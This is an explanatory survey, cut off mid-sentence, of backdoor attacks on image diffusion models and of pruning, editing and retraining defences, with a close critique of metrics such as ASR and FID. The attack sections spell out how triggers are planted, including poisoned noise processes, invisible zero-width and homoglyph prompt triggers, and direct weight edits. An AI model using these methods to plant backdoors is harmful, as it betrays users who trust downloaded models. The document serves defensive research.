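# Removing backdoors from diffusion models and the cost to image quality: pruning, model editing and retraining compared

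## Backdoors in diffusion models and what it means to remove one

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Most users download a trained model's weights (the numbers that fix the network's behaviour) from a public hub such as Hugging Face, perhaps train it a little further on their own pictures, and check that the images look right. An attacker can exploit this by planting a backdoor in the model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern in the starting noise or a word in the prompt. The model makes normal images unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces whatever the attacker chose, for instance an obscene picture in answer to an innocent request.

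Someone who suspects a backdoor can discard the model or try to repair it. Pruning deletes some of the network's channels, model editing rewrites a few weight matrices, and retraining continues training until the trigger loses its effect. All three change weights that the model also uses to generate ordinary images, so a repair can lower its clean quality, which is the quality of its images when no trigger is present.

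### How a diffusion model turns noise into an image

Most backdoor research builds on the formulation that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, usually abbreviated DDPM. One half of it involves no learning. It takes a training image $x_0$ and destroys it over $T$ numbered steps, the timesteps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

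$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

The constants $\beta_t$ control how much noise enters at each timestep. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 timesteps and let $\beta_t$ rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, there is a shortcut from the clean image to any timestep. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. Then

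$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With the schedule above, the factor multiplying the image falls to about 0.006 by the last timestep, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise.

The other half is a network, $\epsilon_\theta$, that receives a noisy image and the timestep and predicts the noise. Training draws an image, a timestep and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula just given, and lowers the squared error of the prediction:

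$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\ \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right\|^2$$

To generate an image, the sampler draws $x_T$ from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ and works backwards. At each timestep it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and, except at the very end, adds a small amount $\sigma_t z$ of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

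The network is a U-Net, which compresses its input to a coarse resolution and then expands it again. Its layers are made of many parallel feature maps, called channels, and it uses the same weights at every timestep. An unconditional model takes no prompt. It generates random images like those it was trained on, such as faces, and the user can supply only the starting noise.

### How a prompt steers the image

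Text-to-image models also take a text prompt as input. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most research on text backdoors. An autoencoder compresses the image into a much smaller latent representation, where all the denoising happens. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and these vectors guide the U-Net as it predicts the noise in the latent. The U-Net has roughly 860 million parameters and the text encoder 123 million, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

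The text reaches the image through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's current representation of the noisy latent, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is a scaling constant and the three $W$ matrices are learned. $W_Q$ turns every image location into a query, while $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn every token into a key and a value. The softmax converts the match between a location's query and the tokens' keys into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the correspondingly weighted mixture of values. Two of the matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, therefore act on the text alone and fix what each word contributes to the picture. An attacker can plant a backdoor there, and a defender can try to edit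 one out. The timestep takes a different route into the network, by simple addition inside the U-Net's residual blocks, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes.

### Triggers in the starting noise

The earliest attacks target unconditional models. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) presented BadDiffusion, which they demonstrated on a model of celebrity faces. Ordinary noise yields a face. Noise with a pair of eyeglasses stamped on it always yields the same picture of a cat. The attacker gets this result by running a second, altered noising process on a share of the training data:

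$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'_0 + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x'_0$ is the target (the cat) and $r$ is an image carrying the trigger. As $t$ grows, the target fades and $r$ takes its place, so the process ends at $\mathcal{N}(r, I)$, which is ordinary noise with its mean moved from zero to $r$. The loss on these examples trains the network to predict $\epsilon$ plus a multiple of $r$, instead of $\epsilon$ alone. At the last timestep that multiple is about one half. Each generation step then subtracts a little of the trigger along with the noise, until the process reaches the cat. The loss on the remaining data is the usual one, so the model still generates recognizable faces. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough, and that the attacker could start from a clean pretrained model and fine-tune it for a few epochs.

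*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) also changes the spread of the noise. Its triggered inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(\mu, \gamma^2 I)$ with $\mu = (1-\gamma)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the trigger and $\gamma$ sets how much noise covers it. The trigger is either a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise or a white square in one corner. The attacker also has to switch to a special sampling procedure to activate the backdoor. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) removed that requirement and generalised the altered process to other noise schedules and to the faster samplers people use in practice, including some on which BadDiffusion fails.

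These three attacks pose similar repair problems. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) showed that they all plant a distribution shift. At each timestep, the triggered input differs from a clean one, on average, by some multiple of the trigger, and the attack trains the network to shift its output to match. A defender who can find that shift can then try to cancel it.

### Triggers in the prompt

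To use a noise trigger, an attacker needs access to the starting noise or, in tasks such as filling in a damaged picture, the image that the model starts from. A text trigger only has to appear in the prompt. An attacker can arrange this with a prompt-improving tool that swaps a character, or by choosing a phrase that people will type anyway. Published attacks put the backdoor in different parts of the model, so a repair that changes only one part may miss it.

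- The text encoder. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, fine-tuned only the encoder, so that a prompt containing a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one receives the same encoding as a prompt of the attacker's choosing. A request for boats on a lake then produces the singer Rick Astley. Injecting one backdoor took under two minutes, and the U-Net stays exactly as its makers released it.
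- The U-Net as a whole. BadT2I, from Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, fine-tunes the U-Net on captions that begin with a zero-width space, a character that readers cannot see but the text encoder still registers. A second loss term ties the model's answers on clean captions to those of a frozen clean copy.
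- The cross-attention matrices. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, used no training at all. They rewrote the projection matrices, 2.2% of the parameters, in under a second, so that the trigger phrase projects to where the target phrase would.
- Either the encoder or the U-Net, through personalisation, the practice of teaching a model a new object from a handful of photographs. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, paired a few photographs of a Chow Chow with the words "beautiful car", and the model thereafter drew the dog whenever those words came up. One variant adds a new token and trains only the text encoder. The other reuses existing tokens and trains only the U-Net, and it succeeds less often, because the old meaning of the words competes with the new one.

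In BadT2I's U-Net attention maps, the trigger token's attention concentrated on the patch when the target was a patch. When the target was a cat in place of a dog, it concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish a cat from a dog. Not all triggers are words. Some of the test models in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) respond to a particular sequence of parts of speech, and *BadBlocks* (2025) describes an image-to-image attack triggered by the style of the input picture.

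### What the attacker makes the model produce

Backdoors in diffusion models have far more varied targets than backdoors in classifiers, which can only cause a wrong label. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) cites this variety as a reason they are harder to study. Most targets fall into four types.

- A fixed image: in one version of TrojDiff, every triggered sample comes out as the same picture of Mickey Mouse.
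- A patch: BadT2I puts a small landscape in the upper left corner and leaves the rest of the scene as the prompt describes it.
- A replaced object: with the invisible trigger, "a dog" becomes a cat in the same setting.
- A style: the triggered prompt yields the requested scene as a black and white photograph.

TrojDiff can also target a whole class of images, so triggered outputs share a subject but are otherwise different. Subtler targets, such as a swapped object or a changed style, are harder to notice because most of the picture still matches the prompt. They are also harder to instil. In the BadT2I experiments, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered generations that show the target, was 97.8% for the landscape patch, 65.8% for replacing a dog with a cat and 75.7% for the black and white style.

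### Removal, detection and rewriting the input

Backdoor removal, which many papers call detoxification, means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. Afterwards, a triggered input should give the kind of image it would have given had no one tampered with the model, and clean inputs should give images as good as before. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) evaluates removal by a low attack success rate (ASR) together with a low Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on both clean and triggered prompts. FID measures how far a set of images lies from a reference set. A model that answered every triggered prompt with a grey smear would no longer produce the attacker's image, but it would fail the requirement that triggered prompts give normal images.

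Several other defences leave the weights unchanged. Some detect whether a model is backdoored. An and colleagues, for example, reconstruct a candidate trigger, stamp it on many samples of noise and check whether the resulting images are suspiciously alike. The owner can then decline to deploy the model, but loses everything useful it had learned. Other methods screen individual prompts as they arrive. T2IShield (2024) looks for unusually uniform cross-attention maps, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) flags suspect prompts by scaling the cross-attention. Such filters rely on signs that not every attack produces. For example, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *PEPPER* that the uniform maps do not appear with EvilEdit or the personalisation attack.

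PEPPER has a language model replace the caption with one that is distant in meaning but would produce a similar image, and add a few unobtrusive details, so that "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". The new caption has to be distant because a text backdoor usually also responds to phrases close in meaning to the trigger. On a model that turned "beautiful cat" into a zebra, "pretty neko" still gave a zebra. In a test on an EvilEdit model, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing left the attack success rate at 99 to 100%, while PEPPER brought it down to 1% or less. PEPPER's FID was worse, however, at 38 against 11 for plain paraphrasing.

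The results were less consistent with long, realistic captions. PEPPER reduced the ASR to zero on the Rickrolling models, but a VillanDiffusion model triggered by "latte coffee" still produced its target about three times in four. EvilEdit's low ASR in that setting is weak evidence for the defence, because the attack already failed on long captions without one. Chew and colleagues state that PEPPER does not remove the backdoor from the model. It needs no access to the weights, which suits people who can use a model only through someone else's service, but the backdoor still works for anyone who runs the same weights without the rewriting step.

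### What the defender has to work with

Research on removal usually assumes a defender who has the full weights and a little clean data but knows neither the trigger nor the target. Chou and colleagues, in the VillanDiffusion paper, assume the user has a subset of the clean training images. An and colleagues instead use clean images generated by the suspect model itself, and found the repair competitive with one that used 10% of the real data. *TERD* (2024), another defence against noise triggers, also assumes the defender has no access to the trigger or the target.

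Checking image quality before accepting a model does little to reveal a backdoor. In the BadT2I experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, the clean model had an FID of 12.97 (lower is better) and the backdoored versions had FIDs between 12.75 and 13.44, so some scored slightly better than the original.

Further training on clean data does not by itself remove a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had the landscape patch backdoor in three ways. After 10,000 steps of normal fine-tuning, the trigger still produced the patch. Inserting the trigger at random positions in the clean captions weakened the backdoor gradually. Inserting it at the start of the caption, where the attacker had put it, eliminated the backdoor soon after fine-tuning began. An and colleagues also found that naive fine-tuning fails against noise triggers.

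The difference between those outcomes is knowledge of the trigger, which the defender lacks. Many removal methods therefore start with trigger inversion, which uses optimisation on the suspect model to search for an input pattern that acts like a trigger. How well the repair works depends partly on how close the reconstructed pattern is to the real trigger.

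## Measuring backdoor removal and image quality together

Most researchers judge a repair by its attack success rate (ASR) and Fréchet inception distance (FID). They calculate each metric in several ways, so two papers' results may not be comparable even when they report the same metric.

### Attack success rate

For $N$ images $x_i$ made with the trigger present, the ASR is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,x_i \text{ shows the target}\,\right]$$

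The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. It is hard to decide whether the statement is true for thousands of images without a person looking at each one.

If the target is one fixed picture, the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which removes backdoors from unconditional models by pruning, counts a triggered image as a success for the attacker when its MSE from the target is below 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of about 3% of the full range. A copy of the target that is brighter by 5% of the range at every pixel has an MSE of 0.0025 and counts as a failed attack, so the ASR can be zero even when the model still produces recognisable copies of the target.

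For fixed-image targets, *BackdoorDM* reports the average MSE with no threshold, and a low value means a strong backdoor. BadDiffusion's average of 0.02 could mean that every image is slightly off, or that most are perfect copies of the target and a few miss it completely.

Pixel comparison does not work when the target is a whole class of images, as in two of TrojDiff's three attacks. The tester then needs a classifier, and ASR is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect the measured ASR. Jiang and colleagues downloaded classifiers for small photographs and handwritten digits that were 98% and 99% accurate, but the one they trained for celebrity faces was only about 80% accurate.

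A class target also keeps the ASR above zero, even after a perfect repair. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs used to train many of these models, has ten equally common classes, one of which is horses. If the target is "horse", a perfectly repaired model should still generate a horse about one time in ten, with or without the trigger. The minimum ASR may be higher for the target class that Jiang and colleagues used on celebrity photographs, which was smiling faces with heavy makeup and slightly open mouths.

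Measuring a backdoor in a text-to-image model requires some way to judge whether an image shows the backdoor's target. According to *BackdoorDM*, the BadT2I researchers trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of their three targets, which takes time and has to be redone for every new target. The EvilEdit researchers used a ready-made image classifier, a Vision Transformer (ViT), whose labels are often much narrower than a target such as "cat". *BackdoorDM* instead gives the image to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text, and asks a yes-or-no question about the target.

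The result depends on which trigger the tester uses. Jiang and colleagues measure removal with the attacker's real trigger. They also compute an ASR with the reconstructed trigger, but a high value there means that trigger inversion worked well. Testing with the real trigger can still miss a remaining backdoor. In one experiment, An and colleagues stopped the real trigger from working after 20 training updates, but a second round of trigger inversion found another pattern that still produced the target.

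Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 triggered images per model. Even if the backdoor failed on all of them, its true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

FID compares two sets of images. The tester passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. Each set of images becomes a cloud of points in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The tester summarises each cloud by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

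$$\text{FID} = \left\|\mu_r-\mu_g\right\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\left(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscript $r$ marks the reference set and $g$ the generated one. The first term grows when the average image moves away from the reference. The second term grows when the variety of the images changes ($\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix). With a single feature, the whole formula would shrink to

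$$\left(\mu_r-\mu_g\right)^2+\left(\sigma_r-\sigma_g\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose a repaired model still produces the right kind of face on average, but all its faces now look alike. The first term stays near zero and the second rises, so the FID gets worse even if each face looks fine on its own.

Clean FID compares images made without the trigger to a reference set of normal images. Trigger FID does the same for images made with the trigger.

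FID compares images using features that Inception learned by classifying everyday photographs, and these can miss faults that a person would notice at once, such as a malformed hand. FID is also computed without the prompts, so shuffling a thousand correct images among their captions would not change it. A repair could therefore damage a model's ability to follow prompts without worsening its clean FID, as long as its images still looked like photographs of the usual range of things.

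Small samples push FID upwards. FID uses a mean and covariance estimated from a finite number of images, and random errors in those estimates add to the measured distance. With $n$ generated images, the mean term alone is too large by about $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_g)/n$ on average. Two batches from the same model would have an FID above zero, and smaller batches would give a higher one. An and colleagues used 2,048 images per score because they had hundreds of models to test, and one model took more than two hours to generate that many 32 by 32 pixel images. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features cannot have full rank when it is estimated from 2,048 images. Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 images.

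Kernel Inception Distance uses the same features as FID but does not assume that they follow a Gaussian distribution, and its estimate does not have this bias. However, both groups measure clean quality by FID, so readers have to use FID to compare their repairs.

### Comparing single images, and images with prompts

The other common metrics work on one image at a time. The Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM) compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows:

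$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{\left(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1\right)\left(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2\right)}{\left(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1\right)\left(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2\right)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two images. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score is averaged over all windows, and identical images score 1. SSIM is often used to measure image quality, but An and colleagues use it to compare triggered outputs with the attacker's target, so a high SSIM in their results means the backdoor still works. SSIM complements a pixel threshold because slightly brightening the whole picture barely lowers SSIM.

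Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) replaces pixels with the features of a neural network:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot\left(f^{\,l}_x(h,w)-f^{\,l}_y(h,w)\right)\right\|^2$$

For each layer $l$, the formula takes the difference between the two images' features $f^{\,l}$ at each position $(h,w)$, weights the channels by $w_l$, squares the result and averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions. A score of zero means no difference. LPIPS works well for evaluating repairs because the tester can give two versions of a model the same prompt and starting noise and measure how much the image changed.

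A CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, usually multiplied by 100. *BackdoorDM* scores clean images against their own prompts (the benign CLIP score) and triggered images against the text of the attacker's target (the target CLIP score).

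CLIP scores vary within a narrow range, so a drop of three points can accompany serious damage to image quality. BackdoorDM reports benign CLIP scores between 24.4 and 27.4 for five attacks meant to turn a dog into a cat, and the model with the lowest score had an FID about twice that of the others.

### Why ASR and FID need each other

Backdoor removal has to be judged by ASR and clean image quality together, because a model so damaged that it produces only grey smears has an ASR of zero, and an unrepaired model keeps all of its clean quality.

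Trigger FID measures whether triggered inputs lead to normal images, but it isn't enough on its own to assess both backdoor removal and image quality, because a high value has two possible causes. The backdoor may have survived, so that the triggered images all show the attacker's cat and are far from the reference set. Or the repair may have removed the prompt's meaning along with the target, so that the model generates incoherent images. Only ASR distinguishes these cases, and the repair needs to be stronger in the first case and gentler in the second.

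Trigger FID can also be low when the backdoor still works. If the backdoor replaces a dog with a cat and leaves the background unchanged, the triggered images still look like ordinary photographs of animals. Their distribution may be close to the reference even though the attack succeeds nearly every time.

The usual pair of numbers can also miss cases where the attacker's target appears without the trigger. Jiang and colleagues set trigger-sensitive parts of a network to zero, without deleting whole channels, and found the target in images generated from clean noise. A tester who looks for the target only when the trigger is present would not count these images. Clean FID should rise if there are many of them, but it may hardly change if the target appears in one image out of several hundred. The remedy is to test clean images for the target as well.

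### BackdoorDM's evaluation scheme

*BackdoorDM* groups these metrics under two headings based on the attacker's goals. Specificity is how well the backdoor works when the trigger is present, and utility is how well the model works when the trigger is absent. The benchmark tests a defence by comparing these metrics before and after the repair. It also records how much time and data each attack needs. The figures below are from the first version, released in February 2025. The benchmark was revised that July and published at the NeurIPS conference the same year.

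Its main addition is a set of three scores from GPT-4o, all in per cent:

- ASR is the share of triggered images that contain the target.
- The preservation success rate (PSR) measures how much of the rest of the prompt survives in triggered images.
- ACC measures how much of the whole prompt appears in images made without a trigger.

To score PSR and ACC, GPT-4o first splits the prompt into pieces it can check, so "three black dogs" becomes "dog", "three dogs" and "black dog". It then turns each piece into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image contains a dog, and answers it. The score is the percentage of yes answers. For PSR, GPT-4o leaves out questions about anything connected with the target, such as colour when the backdoor makes pictures black and white. GPT-4o does all of this in a single query per image, and the instructions include a worked example.

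In the papers by An and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, ACC is the accuracy of detecting which models have a backdoor, not a measure of image quality.

The choice of metric matters a lot in the benchmark's test of five attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5, each meant to turn a dog into a cat. In the table, ASR, PSR and ACC are percentages, and FID and LPIPS are measured on images made without the trigger.

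| Attack | ASR (ViT) | ASR (GPT-4o) | PSR | ACC (GPT-4o) | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.4 | 96.8 | 5.5 | 83.4 | 19.25 | 0.1745 |
| BadT2I | 24.8 | 40.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 17.95 | 0.2133 |
| Personalisation, new token | 76.3 | 88.7 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 18.44 | 0.0055 |
| Personalisation, U-Net training | 43.3 | 51.3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 38.25 | 0.5877 |
| EvilEdit | 37.1 | 61.1 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 17.67 | 0.1783 |

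GPT-4o finds the target more often than the ViT classifier in every row, though the margin varies widely. The personalisation attack that trains the U-Net is more successful than EvilEdit when the ViT is the judge, but less successful when GPT-4o is. BackdoorDM plausibly attributes the gap between judges to the ViT giving each image a single narrow label. Because of this gap, ASRs from different papers cannot be compared without checking which judge each paper used. BadT2I reported 65.8% for this swap using a different model and a different judge, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from each. OpenAI can also update or withdraw GPT-4o, which may leave later researchers unable to reproduce the scores.

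PSR measures what trigger FID misses, but its starting value depends on the attack. Rickrolling replaces the whole prompt, so its PSR is only 5.5%, and a successful repair should raise that to roughly the level of ACC. EvilEdit swaps only the animal, so its PSR is already 85% while the backdoor is active, and a repair can do little more than keep it there. If EvilEdit's PSR falls together with its ASR, that suggests the repair has damaged the prompt's meaning.

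The target CLIP score gives yet another ranking. EvilEdit scores highest, at 26.7, against 23.9 for Rickrolling, although Rickrolling hits the target far more often. The target text describes a whole scene with a cat in it, and Rickrolling fails to reproduce that scene.

FID and LPIPS also rank the attacks differently. The personalisation attack that adds a new token has an LPIPS of 0.0055, so it barely changes images from clean prompts, and its FID of 18.44 should be very close to the original model's. BadT2I and EvilEdit have slightly better FIDs, even though they change images much more. An FID difference of about half a point is weak evidence of how much a change to the weights has altered a model's output, which LPIPS measures far more directly.

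### Reading a published change in FID

Papers on repair usually report the change in FID, written ΔFID, between the backdoored model and the repaired one. There are two ways to compute it:

$$\Delta_{\text{abs}}=\text{FID}_{\text{repaired}}-\text{FID}_{\text{backdoored}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\text{FID}_{\text{repaired}}-\text{FID}_{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{FID}_{\text{backdoored}}}$$

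If the FID rises from 10 to 13.5, the absolute change is +3.5 and the relative change is +0.35. An and colleagues define their change as relative. Jiang and colleagues do not specify which they use, but their figures are almost certainly absolute. Their values for their own method lie between 2.76 and 4.05. If these were relative changes, the FID would have grown to about four or five times its old value, which does not fit their conclusion that the repair reduces image quality only slightly.

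Reporting changes in FID in different units can make similar results look far apart. For VillanDiffusion attacks on CIFAR-10 models, An and colleagues report a relative change of 0.17 for Elijah, their retraining method, while Jiang and colleagues report an absolute rise of 2.76. *BackdoorDM* reports an FID of 13.50 for a VillanDiffusion model on that dataset. If Jiang and colleagues' models started from about the same score, a rise of 2.76 would be a relative change of about 0.20, close to Elijah's. This conversion is rough because the starting score comes from a different team's model, but most of the apparent gap comes from the units.

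The same ambiguity affects the change in ASR. An and colleagues use −1.00 to mean that all of the attacker's successes disappeared. Jiang and colleagues report −0.78 for one group of face models, but also state that enough pruning can remove the backdoor fully. A relative change of −0.78 would leave 22% of the attacker's successes, while an absolute change could mean that the ASR fell from 78% to zero.

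Small samples bias scores upward, which makes a harmful repair look less harmful when the damage is measured as a relative change. An and colleagues argue that 2,048 images are enough because they compare two scores computed from the same number of images. That is a fair defence for an absolute change, since an equal bias in both scores cancels out. In a relative change, however, the bias remains in the denominator. For example, if the true scores are 10 and 13.5 and the small sample adds 5 to each, the measured scores are 15 and 18.5, and the relative change drops from 0.35 to 0.23.

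The score also depends on the reference set, so scores computed against different references are not directly comparable. Jiang and colleagues compare generated images with the real training data, so their score includes the gap between the model's images and real photographs that existed before any attack or repair. A tester can instead use images from a clean copy of the model as the reference. An undamaged model then scores close to zero, apart from the sampling bias, and small amounts of drift are easy to see. However, any change worsens the score, even one that makes the images more realistic.

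Both versions of ΔFID use the backdoored model as the baseline, but the attack may already have reduced that model's image quality. Among BackdoorDM's unconditional models, all trained on CIFAR-10, FID ranged from 13.50 for VillanDiffusion to 58.19 for an attack with an invisible trigger. A rise of 3.5 points would be a relative change of 0.26 for the better model and only 0.06 for the worse one. Repair can even seem to improve quality, and An and colleagues report a ΔFID of −0.31 for one type of model.

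The −0.31 entry lowers their average ΔFID over seven combinations of attack and model from 0.085 to 0.03. The lower figure suggests that the repair barely affects image quality, but two of the other six values are 0.17. When An and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data from 5% to 90%, ΔFID moved between −0.11 and 0.20 with no visible trend, a variation much larger than the 0.03 average. They ran the repair once per model, so some of the scatter may be chance and some may come from differences in how badly each attack had damaged its model.

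Reporting scores for the original clean model, the backdoored model and the repaired model would avoid most of these problems. If the scores were 8, 10 and 13.5, for example, the repair would have made the model 3.5 points worse, leaving it 5.5 points worse than the original. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves usually have the original model, though defenders in the field do not.

### Comparing repairs at equal attack success

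Nearly every repair has a setting that controls its strength, such as the share of channels to prune, the size of an edit or the number of training steps. A stronger setting generally removes more of the backdoor but does more harm to clean images. Comparing two methods at arbitrary settings is therefore not very informative, because either could score better on image quality just by being run at a weaker setting.

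Jiang and colleagues compared two pruning methods. Their own removes the channels that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, while Diff-Pruning, a general technique for shrinking diffusion models, removes those that contribute least to ordinary images. When each method removed about 2% of the channels, Diff-Pruning left both image quality and the backdoor largely intact, so it would have looked like an excellent repair on FID alone. Jiang and colleagues then increased the pruning for each method until the backdoor was gone, and gave both the same amount of fine-tuning afterwards. For BadDiffusion on CIFAR-10, both methods then had an ASR change of −1.00, so their effects on FID could be compared directly. FID rose by 8.37 points with Diff-Pruning and by 3.50 with Jiang and colleagues' method.

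A fuller test would run each method at many settings, measure ASR and clean FID at each, and plot one against the other. A method with lower FID at every ASR is better against the attack tested. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the ASR the owner can tolerate, so an owner who needs an ASR below 1% may prefer a different method from one who would accept 10%. The plot is meaningful only if every test uses the same backdoored model, trigger, judge, reference set and number of images.

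Even a comparison at equal ASR makes repair look easier than it is for a defender. Jiang and colleagues had the real trigger, so they could check whether the backdoor was gone and choose the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated it. A defender has only the reconstructed trigger and cannot be sure when to stop. To be safe, the defender would probably prune more than the minimum and lose more image quality than the published figures suggest.

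## Why changing a model's weights can damage ordinary images

When an attacker trains a backdoor into a diffusion model, the training uses the same parameters for both the normal denoising process and the altered one. Changing weights to remove the backdoor can therefore damage ordinary images too. The damage is greater when those images rely more on the weights being changed.

### Weights that serve both behaviours

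Researchers first studied this overlap in image classifiers. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) tested a defence that deletes neurons from the last convolutional layer of a backdoored classifier, starting with those that clean images activate least. The first deletions had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered images used those neurons. The next deletions removed neurons that only triggered images activated, so the ASR fell while clean accuracy held. Further deletions removed neurons that clean images needed, and accuracy dropped. The attack failed only after 68 to 82% of the neurons were gone, which left a narrow margin before clean accuracy fell.

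Later work on classifiers found that many units serve both the backdoor and the normal task. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) describes removing filters (roughly, channels) one at a time from a backdoored network. Removing some of them raised the loss on both clean and triggered images. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defens* (2024) calls these hybrid filters and explains that a filter is large enough to contain some weights that serve the backdoor and others that serve the normal task, so deleting the whole filter removes both.

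In diffusion models with noise triggers, the weights that carry the backdoor seem to overlap less with those that produce ordinary images. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting 1 to 2% of the channels was typically enough to remove the backdoor, though clean FID still rose.

### What a small change costs

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $L$ its loss on clean inputs and $\delta$ the change that a repair makes. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives

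$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{T}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, or slope, of the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, or curvature. Training moves the weights towards the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero and only the last term remains. If a single weight with curvature $h$ changes by $\delta$, the clean loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the cost, and the same change costs more in a weight with high curvature.

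In a toy model with two weights, the backdoor strength is $w_1 + w_2$. The weights start at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and a repair has to bring their sum to zero. The loss on clean images has curvature 4 in $w_1$ and 1 in $w_2$.

Deleting $w_1$ does $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4\times 1^2 = 2$ units of damage to ordinary images. Lowering $w_1$ by $a$ and $w_2$ by $b$ instead, with $a+b=1$, does $\tfrac{1}{2}(4a^2+b^2)$. This is smallest when $4a=b$, because at any other point, moving a little of the change from one weight to the other would reduce the total. So $a$ is 0.2, $b$ is 0.8 and the damage is 0.4, a fifth of the damage from deletion. Most of the change falls on $w_2$, which contributed nothing to the backdoor. The repaired weights are 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel each other.

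If the curvature of $w_1$ were 0.1, deleting it would cost almost as little as the best possible repair:

| Curvature of $w_1$ | Repair | Change to $w_1$ | Change to $w_2$ | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Delete $w_1$ | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Cheapest change | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Delete $w_1$ | −1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | Cheapest change | −0.91 | −0.09 | 0.045 |

Pruning can therefore be a cheap repair or an expensive one, depending on which channels it deletes.

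Curvature has guided pruning since *Optimal Brain Damage*, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff extended the idea in 1992 with *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, which also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. With that adjustment, deleting weight $w_q$ costs

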